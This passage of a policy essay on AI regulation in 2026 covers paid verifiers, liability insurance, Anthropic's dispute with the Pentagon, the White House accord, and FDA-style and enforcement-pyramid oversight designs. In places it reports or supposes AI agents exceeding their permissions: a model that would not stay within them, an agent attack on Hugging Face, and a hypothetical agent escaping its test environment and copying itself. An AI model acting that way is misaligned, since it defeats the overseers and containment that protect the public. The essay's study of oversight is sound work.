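Under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its verifier. Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, compares this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. As Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes it, the incentive worked like this:

1. A bank bundled many loans together and wanted the top rating, AAA, so that it could sell the bundle as safe.
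2. The bank chose a rating agency and paid its fee.
3. If someone at the agency thought the bundle didn't deserve the rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor.
4. The strict agency lost the fee at once, but a lenient one would suffer for a bad rating only years later, if at all.

Noticing which of its competitors were growing was enough to make an agency lower its standards, even without a bribe. Scholl adds that the eventual penalties never threatened the agencies' survival.

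He expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government demands and to compete on speed and price. People who buy a building usually want it to be fireproof, but some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a government could close a lenient verifier, but the regulator would have to notice the leniency before a disaster and be willing to act. Governments had also certified the rating agencies. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. Connecticut could face the same problem with only five verifiers.

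Random assignment is a better answer to the incentive he describes. If a public body picked the verifier, a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient one, and verifiers wouldn't lose business for being strict. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the objection can be answered. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied private auditors who checked factories' pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited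 cut their pollution.

The auditors in Gujarat could therefore compete to be accurate instead of to please factories. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve alone. A second inspector could also remeasure the same chimney, whereas it is much harder to recheck a claim that a model is unlikely to help cause a catastrophe, so a government would struggle to know which AI verifiers to reward.

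### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer risks its own money if it judges a developer too leniently, whereas a verifier mainly risks its licence.

Suppose an insurer covers an AI developer for up to $1 billion, and weak monitoring of the developer's agents raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1 to 2 percent. That costs the insurer an extra $10 million a year on average. The insurer will charge the developer more or require better monitoring, as nuclear insurers do when a plant falls short of the industry's recommended practices.

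The incentive weakens for the worst accidents. If the insurer pays at most $1 billion, it has no more reason to prevent an accident that does $500 billion of damage than an equally likely one that does $1 billion. Insurers also lack a long record of AI accidents to use in setting prices. Having its own money at stake doesn't always make an insurer careful, and when disasters are rare, carelessness can go unnoticed for years. Before 2008 the American insurer AIG collected fees for years by selling protection against losses on mortgage securities, then needed a government rescue when the losses came.

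### Do companies prefer evaluators with little power?

Anthropic gave METR more access and more freedom to publish than any other evaluator it works with. If companies preferred evaluators with less power, Anthropic would have kept METR on narrow terms, particularly after METR's critical review in May. SecureBio would have been the more attractive partner, since it has a smaller task and needs approval to publish.

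Anthropic's choices are more consistent with a preference for familiar evaluators. It had worked with METR on several reviews, and it says it reserves approval rights for cases where evaluators are still learning how its models work. A familiar evaluator may reassure a company because the evaluator is competent or because the company can predict what it will say. Outsiders would learn more about which reason applies if METR published something that led Anthropic to lose a large customer, and Anthropic was still working with METR a year later.

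AI companies have let outside evaluators examine their models and, more reluctantly, publish their findings, but have kept the decision to release a model. They can also end any of these arrangements. A company could give an evaluator limited power over releases without revealing trade secrets, so secrecy can't explain why companies keep that decision to themselves. For example, a company could promise not to release a model until an outside panel had confirmed that the company had finished every test on its own published list. The panel would need to see a list of completed tests but no model designs. A developer that refused even that would probably be objecting to the delay or to sharing the decision.

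## What happens when a company's safety norms are stricter than the government's?

A company with stricter safety norms than its government usually has no dispute with the government, because most safety rules set a minimum. If the law lets a crane work in winds of up to 38 miles an hour and a firm stops lifting at 30, no inspector will complain. But the two may disagree if the government is the firm's customer and wants the crane to keep lifting at 35. They may also disagree if the firm loses work to rivals that lift in stronger winds and asks for a legal limit of 30 for everybody, which the government doesn't want to set.

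AI companies had both kinds of dispute in 2026. The four levels of acceptance don't work well here, because a company that refuses to remove a safeguard appears to be resisting oversight even though it is being more cautious than the government.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

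Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. That autumn the Department asked for new terms that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI had made things possible that lawmakers hadn't foreseen. The worry about gaps in the law is partly political, since it would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. Amodei also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

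The Department objected mainly to a company having the final say. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk to national security and shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

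Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it this kind of access. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. In the memorandum behind it, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic's behaviour "hostile". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

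### Two courts, two answers

The Department had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She set aside the designation under the first statute, which defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary".

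A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second statute also covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He also found that the Department had excluded Anthropic over a contract term, not its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially designated a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

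The judges also described the limits differently. Lin treated them as only contract terms, because Anthropic can't see how the Department uses Claude or change a model once the Department has it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training, so a defence system might "fail to engage" when the military needed it. Both could be right, since Anthropic can't alter a delivered model but could train the next one to refuse more. The Department tests each new model before using it, which should catch many such refusals, but perhaps not those that appear only in unusual conditions.

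On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, based on three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number to forecast from. In the meantime, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though Lin ruled against the broader ban.

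Neither court decided whether the limits were wise. In an earlier ruling in the California case, the court called that a public policy question outside the lawsuit (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*).

### Did Anthropic act against its own interest?

Anthropic could have deleted two restrictions from a contract at almost no cost. Refusing put the $200 million agreement at risk and, after Hegseth's warning, its other government work. If companies cared only about cost, Anthropic would have agreed. It also kept its restrictions when competitors would not do the same, although in the same month it made its promise to pause development conditional on what competitors did.

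A sceptic could reply that Anthropic expected to gain from refusing. It sells itself as the careful developer, and Michael accused it of using the talks for public relations. It might also have lost staff or recruits by giving in. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so researchers at rival companies evidently cared about the outcome.

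Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but that it also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Nobody could have counted on that in February. I think the refusal is better evidence that a norm influenced a company than any of the positions on state laws, because Anthropic knew about the threat when it refused.

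The government's treatment of Anthropic is also relevant to Tyler's theory that people cooperate less with an authority that treats them unfairly. Anthropic had reason to feel unfairly treated, but in April it briefed officials on its new model Mythos and gave government partners access. In September, four days after the defeat in Washington, Amodei signed an accord with Trump. The company may have cooperated because it wanted the government's business back.

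### When the government is the customer

The Department was buying a product, so its dispute with Anthropic is weak evidence of how the company would treat a safety regulator. A customer can ask for anything legal and go elsewhere if the company refuses. Everyone in the California case agreed that the Department could stop using Claude. The lawsuits arose because officials also used powers that no ordinary customer has.

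The case for the Department is that a military can't plan around a supplier who might object. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If Michael's account is accurate, an officer with minutes to respond to an attack would understandably find that arrangement unacceptable. This is a reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic should be a threat.

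The Washington ruling could matter for regulation because it makes some safeguards commercially risky. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires it to train a model to refuse certain cyberattacks, and California's SB 53 requires the developer to follow that framework. Under Katsas's reading, motive doesn't matter, so the Pentagon could presumably treat the safeguard as manipulation. Keeping the safeguard would be legal, but the developer might lose its defence work. In October, seventeen former national security officials warned that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The officials, several of whom had served in Democratic administrations, were asking the court to reverse the decision.

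Congress could settle much of the dispute by deciding which military and surveillance uses of AI are legal. If it banned the two uses that Anthropic refused, "all lawful uses" would no longer include them. If it expressly allowed them with safeguards, Anthropic could still refuse on the grounds that AI isn't reliable enough, but would find it harder to argue that the law hadn't caught up with the technology.

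The government is sometimes the stricter side. The same administration that wanted fewer limits on Claude in February halted the launch of Anthropic's model Fable in June over cybersecurity concerns.

### What companies asked for in September

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower development. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but Amodei also proposed coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally, which both require rivals or governments to take part.

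On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No American regulator had the power to make OpenAI shelve the release.

The White House offered the companies less than they had asked for. On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*). That day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

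### What the accord asks

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

1. monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
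4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this and making sure that problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. None of the four promises requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or delay a release because of them.

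Parts of the accord describe what some signatories were already doing. OpenAI, for instance, had an internal safety group and a board committee before it signed. The most demanding promise is to use an outside auditor, and most of the visible progress has been on that promise. OpenAI linked its November agreements with four assessors to the accord. Anthropic's October agreement with METR also fits the promise, though it carries out one that Amodei made before the accord existed. Nothing comparable from Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI appears to be public.

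The government has mainly created a body to study the subject. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Crowell & Moring also note that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for officials to examine frontier models before release, so he seemed to move the other way in September.

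### Do companies mean it when they ask for rules?

AI companies may ask for regulation because they think the government allows too much risk but don't want to adopt a costly rule unless their rivals must follow it too.

Developers may also ask for regulation because they expect the government to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cost a developer $500 million and the developer thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing. The request has an expected cost of $10 million, which the developer may be willing to pay to look responsible. The administration's dislike of regulation was publicly known in September.

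We can learn more about which of these motives a company has by looking at whether it gives something up when its rivals don't, whether it supports similar duties in places that might adopt them, whether it specifies who would enforce its proposals, and where it spends its political money. We can't tell the motives apart by asking whether the company already follows the rule it wants, because both predict that it may not.

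Anthropic does fairly well on these tests. It kept its two limits, on weapons and surveillance, in its dealings with the Pentagon when other suppliers raised no such objection. It also endorsed SB 53 before California passed it and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. This makes it more likely that Amodei's call for slower development was sincere, though he could believe in those limits and still have commercial reasons for wanting rivals to slow down.

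OpenAI's record is more mixed. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra presumably cost it revenue while competitors were free to release their own models. But it also had selfish reasons to be careful, because after the attack on Hugging Face, another model that went beyond its instructions could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. SB 53 may have added some pressure if OpenAI's own framework called for holding the model back.

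OpenAI gives up less with its requests for new laws. Its leaders' proposal of 1 December leaves enforcement undecided, and in August it asked California for monitoring that the company already needed. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, had earlier given his own money to Leading the Future, the super PAC that targeted the RAISE Act's sponsor. Because the donation was personal and came well before September, it doesn't prove that OpenAI's later call was insincere.

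The November midterms have made these requests slightly riskier, because the new Congress may take them up. If OpenAI and Anthropic support the FRONTIER Act's requirement to hire licensed verifiers as the bill moves forward, it will be harder to argue that they only wanted credit for asking. It would be a bad sign if they asked Congress to treat the voluntary accord as compliance, much as OpenAI asked California in 2025 to accept a federal agreement instead of its own rules. But Trump could still veto the bill, so a company could support it publicly while counting on him to stop it. Support for a strict state bill that the governor had promised to sign would be more convincing.

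## How can oversight be strict and still be accepted?

Companies can accept strict oversight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a drug company sell a medicine even if the company has spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on it. California and New York have no comparable power over AI models. Drug companies complain about delays and particular decisions, but in April 2023, after a federal judge in Texas suspended the FDA's approval of the abortion pill mifepristone, more than 400 drug and biotechnology executives signed a letter defending the agency's authority.

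### How drug companies came to live with a veto

The FDA gained its power after disasters. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety, and about 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

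In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more. Each incomplete answer restarted the 60-day period after which the drug would be approved automatically. The manufacturer complained to her superiors. While she withheld approval, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

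In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that much of the FDA's strength came from its reputation. Doctors, scientists and legislators believed that the agency was competent and protected patients, so a company that attacked it could expect few allies. The agency also shaped how companies thought about evidence by building its rules around three phases of human trials, which companies organised their research to fit. Many company scientists would now be ashamed to sell a drug without a proper trial. The industry took on the regulator's norms, the reverse of what had happened at Fukushima.

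Drug companies also found the FDA's veto useful. Suppose ten firms sell heart drugs and only two of the drugs work. Without a trusted judge, doctors can't tell which two, and the firms that make them struggle to recover what they spent on research. FDA approval lets doctors identify the drugs that work, so those firms can recover their spending more easily.

Self-interest could explain much of the industry's acceptance, because the executives who signed the 2023 letter had reason to fear that another judge might cancel the approval of their own products. Acceptance also took time. When the FDA moved to take the antibiotic Panalba off the market, Upjohn went to court to keep selling it and did not lose until 1970. The FDA's history is good evidence that companies can accept a regulator's veto, but weaker evidence that shared norms are the reason.

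Congress is now considering a veto with a time limit. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. But the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A reviewer too busy to finish in time would therefore approve the model by default, as under the 1938 law, unless the rules let her restart the review period as Kelsey did.

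Deadlines can also distort decisions. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers in return for faster reviews. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems, though FDA staff disputed the data.

Unlike a pill, an AI model may also change after approval. Four other designs rely less on a single decision and more on supervising a company over time.

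### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end, followed by warnings, then fines, and, at the top, the power to close the business. Officials go up a step when a company won't cooperate and come back down when it does.

This helps a regulator that can't tell an honest disagreement from a delaying tactic. A company with a good reason for doing things differently can explain it at the base and lose very little, while one that is stalling will probably reveal it by missing deadlines or changing its excuse.

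The most severe penalty makes persuasion more effective, even if officials rarely use it. For example, a safety test might delay a model by two weeks and cost the invented developer from earlier $280 million in sales. With annual revenue of $47 billion, the company faces a maximum European fine of $1.41 billion. A one in ten chance of that fine has an expected cost of $141 million, so the company skips the test. But there might also be a one in ten chance that the Commission takes the model off the European market for three months. If a fifth of the company's revenue comes from selling the model in Europe, withdrawal would cost it $2.35 billion, which adds $235 million to the expected cost. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of $376 million, which is more than the $280 million the company would lose by running it.

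The threat fails if the company doesn't believe it. A regulator may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks use every day, and the developer may count on that. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that friendly contact at the base of the pyramid would lead to regulatory capture. They proposed letting public interest groups see the same information as the regulator and join the negotiations. AI developers would probably oppose this to protect their trade secrets.

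There isn't much evidence that the pyramid works as intended. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker (2009) surveyed large Australian businesses about their dealings with the country's competition regulator. They found little sign that officials escalated and relented in this way, and only slight evidence that companies behaved better when officials did.

### A missing test, step by step

Suppose a developer's published framework includes tests of whether a model can find flaws in software, but no test of whether an agent will break out of its test environment and attack outside computers. The European Commission thinks the second test is necessary. Under the AI Act, the case could proceed like this:

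1. **Conversation.** The AI Office asks why the test is missing. The company may have a good answer, for instance that its agents run on machines with no network connection. The case moves up if the company gives no reason, or if its own incident reports contradict the one it gives.
2. **Formal request.** The Office demands logs and internal documents by a set date. A misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The case moves up if the documents show that the agents can in fact reach the internet, or that engineers asked for the test and managers refused.
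3. **Evaluation and order.** The Office, or experts it appoints, run the test themselves. If the agent breaks out in 6 of 200 attempts, the Commission has evidence of a serious risk and can require the company to reduce it. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
4. **Fine.** The company misses the deadline, or adds a test so easy that no model could fail it. The Commission can now fine it.
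5. **Withdrawal.** The company pays the fine and the agents keep escaping. The Commission restricts the model or takes it off the market.

The Commission doesn't have to take every step in order, and it shouldn't if an agent is already attacking a power grid.

Some disagreements would remain after the third step. If the agent never breaks out in 200 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a month could have up to about 150 escapes a month. The company might consider its model safe enough while the regulator wanted 5,000 more attempts. They would be disagreeing about how much risk is acceptable, which they can't settle from the test result.

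### When the state enforces a company's own rules

Under enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite proposed in 1982, the company writes its own safety rules and the state approves, checks and enforces them. The company can choose methods that suit its technology, and the two sides have to argue about their norms before the rules take effect, when the rules are still easy to change.

California has adopted this only in part. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but it doesn't approve the framework first. If the company with the missing test operated only in California, officials could ask it to add the test, but the company could follow a framework without the test and still comply with the law.

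Approval can fail too. If 20 companies each write their own rules, officials have to understand all of them, and a tired official may approve a vague set. But even weak versions of this approach have had some effect. Lori Bennear (2007) compared American factories in states that required them to write plans for cutting toxic waste with factories in other states. Most states with this requirement didn't make factories carry out their plans. Factories that had to plan still reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent relative to the others, though the effect faded after about six years. Unlike the members of Responsible Care, these factories had to plan by law, which may be why the results differ.

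### Safety cases and how they turn into paperwork

In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each platform, an evidence-based argument that the platform was safe enough to operate. Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. It also moved responsibility for offshore safety out of the ministry that promoted oil production, a separation that Japan's nuclear regulator lacked before the Fukushima accident.

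With a safety case, the company can use its own methods, but it has to convince the regulator. Even if an official reviewing the developer's framework hadn't thought of the missing test, she could ask how the company knows that its agents can't escape, and the company would have to answer.

The main criticism of safety cases is that companies learn to produce the document without properly analysing the hazards. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40 percent of the identified hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. The independent adviser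 approved the work without properly checking it.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages this mistake, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying a second team to argue that the system is unsafe. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report came close to that, but Anthropic had agreed to the review. OpenAI's safety cases currently need approval only from OpenAI.

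### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere on site and watch routine daily work. In the missing-test example, a resident inspector might learn in casual conversation that the engineers had wanted the test, and the regulator could raise the issue months before it would otherwise have asked for documents.

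Inspectors who work alongside the industry risk the cultural capture that Kwak described. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore moves its inspectors to another site after seven years at most. AI inspectors would probably need to move sooner, since a developer may replace its methods within a year, but each move loses knowledge of one company's systems. Developers would also worry about an inspector who arrives from a rival's laboratory knowing its secrets, so inspectors would need strict confidentiality duties and perhaps a gap between postings.

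Having inspectors on site isn't enough if nobody acts on what they see. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors had worked at the plant for years and had missed the importance of earlier signs. The previous autumn, the agency's staff had been ready to order the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of December, but they let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

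The METR employees at Anthropic have some of the access a resident inspector would have, but Anthropic can end the arrangement. They would have a resident inspector's authority only if the state employed them or required the company to admit them.

### What California and Congress propose

The idea behind SB 53 came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi and her co-writers at Carnegie write that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed to serious risks. The "trust but verify" approach makes companies produce evidence now so that legislators can write better rules later. On 10 November the Carnegie writers said California still had to strengthen its evaluators, get enough information about serious incidents and respond to recursive self-improvement.

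Eight days later, Governor Newsom released recommendations addressing all three. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The report partly adopts the idea of licensed private regulators from Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on it. California has already moved in that direction by enacting SB 813, the verification bill that had earlier failed, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors.

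The federal FRONTIER Act combines the same designs. The table uses the version introduced in July, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

| | SB 53 today | California's November recommendations | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The company | The state sets a baseline | The company, above federal minimum requirements |
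| Who checks | The state, mainly from what companies publish or report | Licensed auditors | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Emergency stop | None | State order with immediate effect | Commerce Department order lasting 45 or 90 days |

SB 53 has the mild measures at the base of an enforcement pyramid, but its only penalty is a small fine. The state's attorney general can seek at most $1 million, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. For the developer with $47 billion in annual revenue, or about $129 million a day, those fines would be about 0.8 and 8 percent of daily revenue.

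The July bill gives the government strong powers in an emergency but weak ones over less urgent problems. A verifier could conclude that the missing test left the risk too high, but the secretary of commerce could restrict the model only once a catastrophe was imminent. Officials could add the test to the minimum requirements, but they would have to write a new rule. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit behind SB 813, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps earlier. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, likewise complained that the government would see a lot but act only on large events.

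Unlike the state laws, the bill defines acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition includes no number, so a developer and a regulator who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about whether a new cancer drug is worth a small chance of an epidemic. Under the bill, a private verifier makes that judgement first.

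Representative Lori Trahan is revising the bill. The July version would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would have blocked much of what California now recommends. The revised bill, as she summarized it on 19 November, would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), but a week later she had not released the text. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the revision would also add audits of recursive self-improvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

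A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows that a severe penalty can fail to cover the incidents it is meant to address. It would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a powerful AI system and fine a company $20 million a day for refusing. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced in July, began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

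California's recommendations still need the legislature's approval. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom's order of 18 September had asked officials how to bring back two parts of the vetoed SB 1047, outside audits and a shutdown requirement. SB 53 had moved towards what companies already did, so if the legislature passes the new measures in full, researchers will be able to see how developers respond to a state law that moves away from their existing practices.

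### Developers' objections

When California was considering SB 53, the Chamber of Progress argued that it would make developers prepare for "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. The objection is weaker now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' systems. It still applies to the worst cases, because no AI model has caused a mass-casualty disaster. But a regulator that waits for proof that a rare disaster can happen will usually get that proof only when it happens, as Japan's regulator did.

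Officials might also stop a safe model by mistake. A mistaken ten-day shutdown of its only product would cost a developer with $47 billion in annual revenue almost $1.3 billion. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this risk with court review, an expiry date for the order, and a hearing at which the secretary has to justify it. Under California's proposal, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The company could ask a judge to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. That is hard on the company, but a two-week court hearing would be too slow to contain an agent that copies itself in an hour.

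A shutdown order also has no effect on model weights that people have already downloaded, so it would restrict developers that keep their models on their own servers more than those that release their weights.

Developers complain most persistently about having to answer to many regulators, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to Newsom. Trahan's revised bill would make this problem worse than her July version would. A developer might have to report one incident to California within 48 hours, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and to Homeland Security within 15 days. Regulators could remove much of the burden by accepting the same report. But a shared report wouldn't settle a disagreement over substantive standards, such as when California wants a test that federal regulators consider pointless. A developer's only protection then is a federal standard strict enough that states see no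 need to add to it.

### Who will judge the evidence?

All four designs assume that officials can recognise a bad argument. The EU's enforcement team of 38 sent its first requests to more than 30 companies, so it had roughly one official per company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff in 2024 for 94 operating power reactors, or about 30 per reactor, though many worked on other things, such as medical uses of radiation.

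Pay makes the shortage hard to fix. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Most American federal civil servants can't earn much more than $197,000 a year, less than a seventh of that. Some experts will accept lower pay for the sake of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But a regulator can't staff 30 inspection teams with people willing to give up most of their income.

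Licensing auditors would let the state draw on experts paid private-sector salaries, but someone still has to judge the auditors, and the FAA's few dozen overseers couldn't keep up with the 1,500 Boeing staff doing work it had delegated. Auditors also want to be hired again, and Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In response, the November recommendations suggest that the state might assign auditors itself, and would let it revoke the licence of any auditor that loses its independence or expertise.

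Congress could spend more on the federal testing centre, now called CAISSI. A June draft bill by Trahan and Obernolte would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about ten times the centre's present budget, although Congress often authorises money that it never provides.

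Developers could also pay for reviews, as drug companies do. In the 2026 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that included clinical data. If ten AI developers each submitted four major models a year at that price, the regulator would receive about $187 million, nearly 19 times CAISI's budget. Fees make a regulator depend on the industry for money, which critics of the FDA have complained about for years. But if the law sets the fee and the company owes it whatever the reviewer decides, the company can't punish a strict reviewer by taking its business elsewhere.
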